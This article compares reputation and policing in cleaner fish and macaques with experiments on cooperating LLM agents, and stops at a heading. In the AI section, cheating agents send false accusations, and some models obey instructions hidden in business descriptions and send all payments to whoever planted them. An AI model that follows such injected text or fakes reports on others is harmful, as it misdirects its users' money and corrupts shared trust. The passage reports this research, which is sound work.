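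At the crowded site, cleaners given cortisol stroked small clients more often than the control fish did, and they bit large clients more than small ones. At the sparse site, the cleaners given cortisol bit more overall, especially small clients. Cortisol therefore produced something like deception only where cleaners normally adjust to an audience.

It is less certain that the cleaners were deceiving clients. At the crowded site, the difference in biting between large and small clients arose mainly because cleaners bit small clients less. They did not bite large clients significantly more than the control fish did. Binning and colleagues acknowledge that hungry cleaners may have been advertising good service simply to attract more clients. They also compared only two sites, which may have differed in other ways.

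If biting cleaners do deceive clients, the deception depends on most other cleaners being honest. A client that sees a small fish getting good service is usually right to approach. If biting cleaners became common, that sight would be a less reliable sign of an honest cleaner, and clients would do better to ignore it.

### What happens when cleaners become scarce

Cleaners do not manage their reputations everywhere. Wismer, Pinto and colleagues compared cleaners from different reefs in *Variation in Cleaner Wrasse Cooperation and Cognition* (2014), and found that those from a reef with few fish typically did not adjust their behaviour to an audience. Because the fish came from different places, it was hard to tell whether the low density was the cause.

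Cyclones in 2014 and 2015 and a coral-bleaching heatwave in 2016 then reduced fish density at Lizard Island, on reefs where researchers had already tested cleaners. Triki and Bshary (2019), in *Fluctuations in coral reef fish densities after environmental disturbances*, found that the overall density of reef fish fell by 68% at two sites. Triki (2019), in *The cognitive ecology of the cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus*, reported that cleaners declined even more, by 80%.

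When there were fewer cleaners per client, visitors more often arrived when a cleaner had another client to serve. Yet fewer of them left when the cleaner made them wait, presumably because leaving was a worse option now that the next cleaner was further away and probably busy too.

Triki and colleagues then caught 20 cleaners at the two sites and gave them two tests. One was the test with a watching plate. In the other, a cleaner chose between two plates with one piece of prawn each. The "resident" plate stayed until the cleaner had eaten from it, but the "visitor" plate disappeared if the cleaner went to the resident first. A cleaner could therefore get both pieces by starting with the visitor, and each cleaner had up to 200 trials to learn to do so.

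Cleaners caught after the disturbances responded less to the watching plate than earlier cleaners had (*p* = 0.028) and largely failed to learn to choose the visitor first (*p* = 0.007). The earlier tests used different fish and a slightly different procedure. The 2016 fish had five rounds with the watching plate, whereas fish in earlier studies had 20 or 30. The difference in learning to choose the visitor first is harder to attribute to procedure.

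Triki considers four explanations:

- Less strategic cleaners may settle or survive better where there is little competition.
- Young cleaners may have grown up without seeing clients leave, and so never learned to prevent it.
- Adults may have learned that clients now stay anyway.
- The heat may have damaged the cleaners' brains or otherwise impaired their decisions.

One of the two sites lay in a sheltered lagoon that the cyclones had not damaged, so conditions there had changed only about four months before the tests. Cleaners can live up to five years, and many of those tested had probably been adults before the bleaching. This favours relearning over differences in upbringing at that site, but does not rule out heat damage. A genetic change is unlikely because cleaner larvae drift in open water before they settle on a reef.

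Relearning would also fit the inequality above. If visitors stay regardless of what they see, *d* falls towards zero, and a cleaner gains nothing by forgoing mucus in front of them. The cleaners' apparent decline in skill may then have been a reasonable response to their new market.

In later work in the same thesis, a fall in cleaner density was the main predictor of poor performance over several years of surveys and tests. Places with many cleaners also had many large clients, however, so Triki doubts that the ratio of supply to demand explains the results. Cleaners from dense populations had larger forebrains for their size, with about 40% more neurons in relative terms. Fish with larger forebrains tended to use the strategy that suited their home reef, which was sophisticated behaviour where cleaners were common and simple behaviour where they were rare. Performance in the tests did not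 predict the differences in forebrains. Triki expects the sophisticated behaviour to return if cleaner numbers recover.

### Reputation in chimpanzees and bonobos

Cleaner fish sometimes do better than apes in tests based on the fish's own way of life. Salwiczek and colleagues reported in 2012 that adult cleaners outperformed chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys in the test with a visitor and a resident plate. Prétôt and colleagues later adjusted the task and found that monkeys improved, so part of the gap came from the original design.

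Tests of reputation in apes have given mixed results. Russell, Call and Dunbar (2008) let apes watch one person give food to a beggar and another refuse. Chimpanzees then spent more time near the generous person, but bonobos, gorillas and orangutans showed no clear preference. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that five-year-old children shared more and stole less when another child was watching, whereas chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a groupmate was watching.

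Chimpanzees may still care about an audience in some situations, since the observers in their test did not go on to choose a partner, as a watching client does. The children's observers did not either, but the children still changed their behaviour.

Krupenye and Hare (2018) showed bonobos characters that helped or hindered others. The bonobos tended to prefer the hinderers, perhaps because hindering looked like a sign of dominance and a dominant individual could be a powerful ally. Reputation only encourages cooperation if observers want cooperative partners, as client fish do when they choose a gentle cleaner.

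### Conditions for reputation to work

Partner choice works only when partners have real alternatives and use them. The University of Exeter's *Cleaner fish* reports that cleaners at 17 of 24 stations cheated more during boat noise. Clients did not leave or retaliate, and they let the cleaning go on longer than normal. The other stations were still there, but the clients may have been too distracted to go to them.

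For reputation to affect partner choice, clients that have yet to choose must be able to observe the cleaner's conduct. In the Red Sea, a cleaner's previous interaction affected a client's decision only if the client arrived within about five seconds of its end. A cleaner's bad reputation therefore lasts little longer than the presence of witnesses, and a bite that only the victim notices does not put off other clients. For a reputation to last longer, clients would have to remember individual cleaners or pass on what they had seen.

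Finally, *the observers' later choices must matter to the one they observe*. Pinto tested this with plates that held different amounts of food and with four species of client, from a small resident damselfish to a large visiting wrasse. Cleaners treated their current client better when the bystander was more valuable relative to that client.

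## Partner choice and reputation among AI agents

A cleaner fish's bad reputation fades within seconds, because client fish judge only what they have just seen. A platform for AI agents can store every transaction and put a partner's history into an agent's context before the agent decides how to treat that partner. The history helps only if it is accurate, agents act on it, and they have some way to avoid bad partners.

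### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early test of reputation among language-model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each started with 10 units. In every round they met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Roles alternated from round to round. The average holding would reach 30,720 units after 12 rounds if every donor gave everything, and would stay at 10 if nobody gave.

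The design was meant to stop any two agents from meeting twice, so that a recipient could never repay its donor. The published rules cannot entirely prevent repeat meetings, because 12 agents in alternating roles have only six possible partners each, but the prompts did not remind agents of their own earlier meetings. Before giving, a donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round and to whom, what that third agent had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After the game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations.

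Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. Giving rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then crashed. Two of the five Claude runs failed, and agents in those runs gave an average of 44% and 47% of their units in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

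Longer records seemed to help giving grow. When donors saw only the recipient's own last gift, giving increased less among Claude agents, and the increase among Gemini agents disappeared. A longer record lets a donor recognise when a recipient was justified in refusing to help a cheat.

Reputation may not explain all of the rise. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. If Claude tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, giving would increase even if no agent looked at the records. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a different setting by adding a neutral condition without selection. Anagnou and Salge also object, as they do with the naming game, that the experimenters told the agents what to maximise.

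In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters, and their average holdings fell substantially. Claude agents did it in only 0.06% of encounters but ended up somewhat richer than without the option.

### Accurate records and newer models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models played in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

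| Arrangement | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no support | 7% |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past moves | 32% |
| The same, plus a record of its past partners' moves | 23% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| Agents may let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
| Agents may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

Even a selfish agent could have earned more points by cooperating in the games with records. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 2 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 3. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a player could expect to play five. If everyone refused to cooperate with known defectors, a steady cooperator would earn 5 × 2 = 10 points, and a defector would earn 3 + 4 × 1 = 7.

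The agents responded more to bad records than to good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. If having no record leads to more cooperation than having a good one, agents have a reason to keep changing names. However, agents lacked a record only in the first round, so the difference may simply reflect a decline in cooperation as the game went on.

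The average fell from 32% to 23% with the additional information about past partners, which seems to contradict the donor game. But the margins of error were 14 and 10 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Learning the value of a reputation

Agents might make better use of reputation if they learned from experience that a good one benefits them. Learning this is difficult because the reward arrives late and indirectly. An agent gives to a partner, the partner reports the gift, the report changes the agent's reputation, and a third agent then decides whether to be generous to the first.

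*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that calculates the effect of each step between an agent's giving and its later payoff, then multiplies these effects. It adds no bonus for cooperating. Suppose that giving one more unit lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its reputation by 0.5, that each point of reputation leads the next partner to give 0.8 units more, and that each unit received raises the recipient's payoff by 3. The extra unit then returns 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 the agent gave up, so the agent should give it. The agent cannot see how others decide, so it builds a model of each one from their public behaviour.

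In the main test, one learning agent joined two others that followed fixed rules. One of these gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good, and the other never gave anything. The learner chose how much to give and what to report. It reached 99% of the full-cooperation payoff, while agents trained with standard reinforcement-learning methods learned to give almost nothing to anyone.

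When each pair met only once, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, the learner's payoff fell to 79%. It still adjusted its gifts to its partner's reputation, but it came to give the same report whatever the partner had done. An agent trained only on its own reward may therefore learn to protect its own reputation without learning to report honestly on others.

These learners were small neural networks, not language models. The experiment also assumed a population that already rewarded a good reputation. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which cooperation did not arise from scratch among learning agents unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra internal reward.

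### Gossip between agents

The experiments with records gave every agent accurate information about past moves. On many platforms, only the two parties to a transaction know what happened, and others must rely on their reports. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports are enough.

Their agents also met as donors and recipients, with partners assigned at random. A donor could accept a loss to give the recipient a larger benefit, or do nothing. Only the recipient saw the choice, and it then sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, which included praise, neutral comment and criticism. Each agent used its language model both to write these messages and to choose its moves. Before each move, its context contained its past experiences, the full log of public messages and an instruction to pursue its own long-term gain. It also regularly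 wrote reflections on how to do better, which went into its memory.

Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times per model, with and without messages, in a version with no fixed end. The shares of decisions in which donors gave were:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
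| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The last three figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. But the overall effect is large, and six of the eight models never gave without gossip.

The reasoning models generally gave only when it was in their interest. When agents knew the number of rounds in advance, they had no reason to protect their reputations in the last round. If they expected everyone to refuse to give in that round, they also had no reason to give in the one before, and so on back to the first. The reasoning models mostly refused to give when the number of rounds was known, even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Reasoning models also gave more when future rewards counted for more. When a donor refused to give, reasoning models usually criticised the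 donor, whereas chat models mostly commented neutrally.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was good. Even when told this, several models did worse than with full messages. A sentence can convey what a donor did and why the sender disapproves, so readers do not have to guess the sender's standard.

Zhu and colleagues also introduced agents that tried to exploit the others. A silent agent never gave help, and it received less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two cheats praised each other and falsely accused honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the cheats, because they compared the messages with their own experience. This defence may be weaker on a large platform, where an agent has no experience of most of the agents it reads about and one operator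 can run thousands of false accounts.

These results are not evidence that gossip works better than a factual record, although they are much higher than the 32% that Tewolde and colleagues found with accurate records. The two experiments used different games and mostly different models. Zhu and colleagues also made future payoffs more valuable and had agents reflect on their strategy.

### When agents judge in private

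Gossip in this experiment was public, so every agent read the same messages. If agents instead observe each other separately and don't share their judgements, a single mistake can spread.

Many theoretical reputation rules label each agent good or bad based partly on whom it helped. Under a rule called *stern judging*, an agent is good if it helps a good partner or refuses a bad one, and bad if it does the opposite. Suppose agents A and B both watch C help a good partner, but B mistakes the help for a refusal. A then considers C good, and B considers C bad. When D helps C, both see it correctly, but A labels D good for helping a good agent and B labels D bad for helping a bad one. If E then refuses to help D, A and B disagree about E as well.

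Let *x* be the share of agents on whom two observers agree, and *e* the chance that exactly one of them misperceives an act. They will agree about the next donor if they already agree about the recipient and see the act the same way, or if they disagree about the recipient and one of them makes a mistake that cancels the disagreement. The new level of agreement is therefore

*x*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *x*)*e*.

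For any ordinary rate of error, repeated judgements reduce agreement between two observers towards 50%, the level expected by chance. If each observer independently misperceives 5% of acts, the chance that exactly one of them misperceives a given act, *e*, is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and ten rounds of judgements reduce agreement from 100% to 56%. An honest agent then cannot protect its reputation, because many of its partners will disagree with others about whom it should have helped.

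Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that many rules that sustain cooperation when reputations are public fail when judgements are private and noisy. More lenient rules spread less disagreement. Under *simple standing*, an agent becomes bad only by refusing to help a good partner, so both observers would consider D good for helping C. Judging agents only by whether they help avoids the problem entirely, but it penalises justified refusals. Vallinder and Hughes describe another weakness of this rule. In a population where everyone helps, agents that help indiscriminately do as well as those that check reputations, and if indiscriminate helpers become common, cheats can return.

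AI agents can largely avoid private misperception by reading one shared log. They may still interpret it differently, as the experiment with unexplained ones and zeros showed. A false entry can also mislead all of them, so the log's value depends on who can write to it.

### Ratings in a public registry

ERC-8004, a blockchain standard that lets anyone register or rate an agent, provides evidence from real use. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

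| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

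Most registered agents were placeholders, and hardly any ratings referred to a transaction that others could check. Reviewers did not have to provide evidence, so a rating without it isn't necessarily fake. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use, and found that only 6.2% had.

They flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because one company may set up accounts for many independent users. *AgentValve* (2026), which repeats these figures, more cautiously calls the groups "candidate coordinated campaigns". Other patterns suggest automation. Some groups worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

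The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second account. A rating typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. On Base, agents whose income could be traced had received a median of 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of a rating.

One rating can also outweigh all the others, because the registry's summary is a plain average and accepts almost any number. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, a reviewer needs to enter

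(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. If the registry limited ratings to 100, an agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* would need *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings to raise its average to *t*. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need two to reach 90. The median agent in the data needed only one.

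Even honest ratings are hard to compare because some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label, while some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The designers of ERC-8004 intended other services to filter and interpret the raw ratings, but Xiong and colleagues report that the expected systems for tracking reviewers' reputations do not yet exist. Their study did not examine whether anyone relied on the scores or lost money as a result.

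Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a payment or a completed task. On its own, this would not stop an operator from paying its own agent through a second account and getting the money back, minus fees. Xiong and colleagues also propose a deposit that a reviewer loses if a rating proves false, and a limit on the influence of each group of related accounts. *AgentValve* similarly limits the total trust that honest agents extend to a group of strangers, so adding fake members does not increase it. A reputation system could also give more weight to reporters that have been reliable in the past.

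### Whether agents shop around

A good record attracts business only if agents compare partners. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in a simulated market where agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and was told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. It could search for businesses, question them, receive offers and pay for one.

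The agents rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, but in one market it still chose the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. This habit does not harm a customer when the offers are equally good, but the agent will miss a better offer that arrives later.

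When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better results.

In this market, a business gains more by answering quickly than by treating customers well. Cleaner fish treat their clients better when other clients are watching and would leave if they saw bad treatment. A business has no such incentive if agents accept whichever offer arrives first.

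Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards and "50,000+ satisfied customers". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more. These two and GPT-4o were also vulnerable to instructions hidden in a description, and often sent all payments to the business that planted them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully and be harder to fool.

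The simulated market had no history, so agents did not return to a business that had served them well or avoid one that had cheated them. The experiment therefore tested partner choice but not reputation. The games described earlier did test reputation, but the experimenters assigned partners, so an agent could refuse to give but could not look for someone else. None of these experiments let agents use reputation to choose a partner, as a client fish does when it swims to another station after seeing a cleaner bite.

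In practice, some agents will not be free to choose their partners. A company may have a contract with one supplier and instruct its purchasing agent to use that supplier. If the supplier's agent cheats, the purchasing agent can only report this to its operator. The supplier then risks losing the customer only if the operator reads the report and can change supplier. None of the experiments covered this situation.

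Agents tied to one partner can still cooperate, because each can respond to how the other behaved last time. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents with a fixed partner achieved 59% of the possible gain, almost twice as much as agents that met strangers with track records. When they simulated operators switching to whichever models earned the most, the figure for fixed partners rose to 99%.

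## Policing by powerful individuals in primate groups

A fight between two monkeys can draw in relatives and allies on both sides. In several primate species, a third animal sometimes stops the fight without favouring either side. It may walk up and stand nearby, place itself between the opponents or threaten both at once. Primatologists call this *impartial intervention*, and it is what most of them mean by policing.

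Impartial intervention in a fight is less common than taking sides, for instance to help a relative. It also differs from punishment, which singles out the wrongdoer. An impartial intervener treats the attacker and the victim alike, so it doesn't need to know who started the fight. But it has to approach animals that are already chasing and biting each other, a risk that honeybees avoid when they police by eating eggs.

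### How power makes intervention cheap

The most detailed data come from a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, monkeys from southeast Asia, at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia. In *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005) report that during 156 hours of observation, the group's 48 adults and subadults took sides in fights 1,135 times and intervened impartially 447 times.

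Of the impartial interventions, 189 (42%) ended the fight or reduced its intensity within five seconds. Three of the four adult males and the top-ranking female made 138 of these, an average of 34.5 each, which leaves 51 for the other 44 animals. (The paper gives the others an average of 5.8, but that would bring the total to more than 189.) Almost all the fights these four policed were between animals unrelated to them.

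To measure power, the researchers counted *silent bared-teeth displays*, in which a monkey draws back its lips to show its teeth. In almost every pair, only one of the two ever gives this signal, and that monkey usually yields when they come into conflict. The researchers used only the 1,218 displays that monkeys gave in peaceful situations. A monkey's power score depends on how many displays it received and how evenly they came from different group members:

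power = *T* × *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ.

*T* is the total number of displays received, and *p*ⱼ is the share that came from group member *j*. With logarithms to base 2, a monkey that receives 40 displays has a power score of 0 if they all come from one sender (*H* = 0), 40 if they come equally from two (*H* = 1), and 120 if they come equally from eight (*H* = 3). A high score therefore requires many group members to agree that the monkey is strong. In the Yerkes group, the average score was 81 and the top male's was 1,101.

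Monkeys responded with aggression to 8% of impartial interventions and 14% of interventions that took sides. But averaged over individuals, the rate was about 15% for both, so impartiality itself seems to offer little protection. The overall rate was lower for impartial interventions because animals that others rarely attacked made most of them.

Among the 12 monkeys with above-average power, power scores explained over 90% of the variation in how much aggression their policing provoked and how well it worked, after correcting for how often they intervened. The top male's data strongly influenced these fits. Among the 33 monkeys with below-average power, the scores predicted little.

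Agreement matters because many fights involve several animals, and any one of them could turn on the intervener. If all of them already accept that the intervener is stronger, it may only have to approach to stop the fight. The peaceful signals express this acceptance before a fight begins. Flack and de Waal (2007) found that pairs that exchanged these signals groomed and reconciled more, and fought less, than pairs that signalled only during conflicts or not at all.

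Suppose that an intervener gains *b* if it stops a fight, which it does with probability *s*, and loses *L* if a participant retaliates, which happens with probability *v*. Intervening pays when

*sb* > *vL*.

Most of the benefit of a stopped fight goes to other group members, so the intervener's own benefit, *b*, is probably small. If *b* is 2 and the loss from retaliation, *L*, is 20, a weak monkey that succeeds 30% of the time and meets retaliation 15% of the time gains 0.6 and loses 3 on average. A powerful monkey that succeeds 80% of the time and meets retaliation 1% of the time gains 1.6 and loses 0.2. Power raises the expected gain and lowers the expected loss, so a powerful animal can benefit from policing even if its share of the benefit is small.

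Flack and colleagues also modelled how inequality affects a whole group. In their model, an intervention succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*rg*), where *g* is the gap in power between the intervener and the stronger fighter, and *r* sets how fast success rises with the gap. If *r* is 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of success and a gap of 3 gives 95%. As power becomes more unequal, the average harm from conflict first rises and then falls. When two animals are moderately unequal, they still fight often and the weaker one suffers more, whereas very unequal animals rarely fight. This suggests that a fairly equal group would have to go through a period of more harmful conflict before it could benefit from policing. The link between power and success is an assumption of the model, so the model can't confirm it.

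### Removing three males

Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, tested what policing does for a group by temporarily removing the animals that did most of it. On randomly chosen days, about once every two weeks for 20 weeks, they confined the three policing males indoors for ten hours, where the males could still see and hear the group. They left the top female in the group because removing her might have disrupted the ranks of the other females. They began observing two hours after each removal and continued for eight hours, for a total of 78 hours. They compared these observations with 156 hours of observation when every animal was present, using data only from the 45 other adults and subadults.

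| Average per animal | Males present | Males removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conflicts followed by friendly contact | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Intensity of interveners' aggression (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.13 | 3.57 |
| Intensity of aggression redirected at bystanders | 2.47 | 3.08 |
| Rate of one-to-one aggression | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Rate of grooming received | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Biting also increased, play decreased, and animals more often joined an intervener in attacking another animal. All these changes were statistically significant except the rise in one-to-one aggression, which narrowly missed the threshold after correction for multiple tests.

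Flack and colleagues conclude that the males prevented fights as well as stopping them. Observers recorded 1,111 conflicts with the males present (7.1 an hour) and 570 without them (7.3 an hour), which is only weak support for prevention. The first total may include the males' own fights, which would hide some of the increase among the other animals. There is better evidence that fights became rougher, drew in more attackers and less often ended in reconciliation when the males were absent.

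No other monkey took over the males' role. Interventions calmed a fight 28% of the time with the males present and 24% without them, which was not a significant difference. The monkeys did not seem to compete for the vacant ranks, since they were no more likely to fight back when attacked, and subordinates attacked higher-ranking animals less than usual. When vets permanently removed a sick, low-ranking female near the end of the study, none of the harmful changes appeared.

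### Smaller circles of grooming and play

Every 15 minutes, the observers also noted which animals were grooming, playing, sitting in contact or sitting within arm's reach. *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) used these records to map who interacted with whom.

Taking three males out of a group also removes their links to the others. A female with five grooming partners, two of them policing males, would be left with three even if her behaviour had not changed. The researchers therefore deleted the males from the data for ordinary days and compared the result with the data from days when the males were actually absent. If the female had only two partners on those days, the extra loss would reflect a change in behaviour.

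In this comparison, animals had fewer grooming partners (*p* = 0.009) and fewer play partners (*p* = 0.027) when the males were away. The number of partners they sat in contact with did not change, and the number they sat near rose slightly, but not significantly. The animals that an individual sat near were more likely to sit near each other as well, a sign of cliques. In the grooming, play and contact networks, well-connected animals mixed more with each other and less with poorly connected ones.

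The networks also had less *reach*, meaning that each animal had fewer others within two steps of it than expected from its number of partners. If A grooms B, B may then groom C, so reach helps friendly behaviour to spread. It can also spread fights when B supports A and C supports B. Flack and colleagues suggest that monkeys can safely keep wide networks while somebody is controlling fights, and that they otherwise interact with fewer others. This would explain the changes in grooming and play, but the results are too mixed to say that all four networks shrank.

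### Whether policing caused the difference

Both papers describe the same removals from one group, made on about ten days. The 45 animals that provided data were all reacting to the same events, so their responses are not 45 independent tests.

The removals also changed more than policing. They left only one adult male in the group, and the three removed males were well connected in three of the four networks. Flack and colleagues found nothing exceptional about these males' other social roles, apart from their power. But the low-ranking female is a weak control because she differed from the males in sex, rank and power as well as in policing. Removing a powerful male that rarely intervened would be a better control.

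Crast's *Contribution of adult sex ratio to trauma and reproductive output* cites a 2011 study of other pigtailed macaques, by Ha and colleagues, that found less contact aggression in groups with males present. That finding fits the Yerkes result but doesn't separate policing from the other effects of having males around.

Removing one animal can also change relations within a family. *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch* describes a rhesus macaque group from which researchers removed a high-status female. Severe aggression in the group fell from nine incidents to six over three months, but all six took place within one family line, which had accounted for four of the earlier nine.

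### Policing among rhesus macaques

Rhesus macaques are more aggressive than pigtailed macaques, and some researchers expected power among rhesus to be too evenly spread for policing to work. Three papers test this with data from the same seven captive groups in California, each with more than 100 animals, so their results are not independent. The first, *Network Stability Is a Balancing Act of Personality, Power, and Conflict Dynamics*, by McCowan, Beisner and colleagues, found that groups with more successful interventions had less wounding, and that males succeeded more often than females.

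*Policing in Nonhuman Primates* (Beisner and McCowan, 2013) distinguishes between kinds of intervention in fights. Of 5,485 interventions, 440 were impartial. The fighters retaliated against only three of these, but they retaliated in 253 of 556 cases in which an animal helped a weaker relative in a one-to-one fight.

Groups with more successful impartial interventions in fights of three or more animals had fewer injuries. The fitted model predicted 45 times as many wounds per animal in the group with the lowest rate of such interventions as in the group with the highest. In the paper's injury counts, however, the worst group had only about seven times as many injuries per animal as the best. A model with two explanatory variables and seven data points can easily exaggerate an effect.

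Beisner and McCowan also argue that policing need not be impartial. Animals that helped an unrelated, weaker fighter usually already outranked the opponent and had no close bond with the fighter they helped. Groups in which animals more often helped unrelated fighters in larger conflicts had less severe aggression. In the mating season, however, interveners were more likely to mate with an animal they had helped in a one-to-one fight, so some of this help may have been courtship.

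In the third paper, *Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals*, Beisner, Hannibal and colleagues found that power was highly concentrated after all. Most animals received few or no submissive signals, and a small number received many. In five of the seven groups, power predicted both impartial policing and help for weaker non-relatives.

Removals from rhesus groups have given less clear results. *High rates of aggression do not predict rates of trauma* (Beisner, Wooddell and Hannibal, 2019) compared aggression with injuries in six groups. Under ordinary conditions, more impartial intervention was associated with fewer injuries. After temporary removals of the policers, higher rates of aggression were associated with fewer injuries. After the permanent removal of a high-ranking male, higher rates of severe aggression by adult males were also associated with fewer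 injuries. Perhaps some of this aggression settled disputes before they led to serious wounds. In any case, aggression is a poor measure of harm, and the Yerkes experiment measured aggression and biting but not injuries.

The male in the permanent removal was a *natal male*, meaning he still lived in the group he was born in. Wild males usually leave at maturity, but captive males cannot, and a mother's family may help a son rise in rank. Managers sometimes remove such males to calm a group. Pritchard, Beisner and Nathman (2024) studied these removals in five groups in *Social stability via management of natal males in captive rhesus macaques*. After the removals, more animals attacked higher-ranking ones. Not all the groups became stable, and not all the top males benefited. Pritchard and colleagues conclude that removing natal males indiscriminately is unreliable, because the effect depends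 on how each male fits into his group.

All of these studies took place in captivity, where animals can't easily avoid each other. Cowl, Walker and Shultz (2021), in *Reproductive males are effective at managing conflict in captive Sulawesi crested macaques*, found that both aggression and intervention were less frequent when the macaques had more space. Policing may therefore matter less in the wild.

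### Chimpanzees as arbitrators

Chimpanzees also intervene impartially, though rarely. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues, 2012) covers groups at four zoos. At Gossau, in Switzerland, keepers had just added three females to a small group, and a young male was overthrowing the top male. These two males policed 69 of 438 conflicts, or 16%. They most often approached and waited, or ran between the opponents. Sixty of the 69 conflicts ended immediately, and the males met with aggression only once.

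Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues tested three explanations for policing. If males police to hold down rivals, they should intervene in fights between males. If they police to keep new females from leaving, they should intervene in fights between females. If policing keeps the group stable, high-ranking animals of both sexes should police all kinds of fights, especially when the fights are large or violent or the group is unsettled. At Gossau, the arbitrators intervened in fights between any combination of sexes and were far more likely to stop those with more than two participants. Females also policed at two of the other zoos.

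| Zoo | Social conditions | Conflicts | Share policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau | Unstable | 438 | 15.75% |
| Basel | Unstable | 66 | 6% |
| Arnhem | Unstable | 376 | 2.7% |
| Arnhem | Stable | 365 | 0.8% |
| Chester | Unstable | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Chester | Stable | 256 | 0% |

The link between policing and instability is weaker than it appears in the table. The absence of policing in Chester's stable period is uninformative, because even at the rate from its unstable period, 256 conflicts would have produced less than one case on average. The comparison at Arnhem rests on 13 cases. At Arnhem and Chester, the researchers also left out cases in which the arbitrator merely approached a fight, which made up almost half of the cases at Gossau.

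### Stopping fights but not thefts

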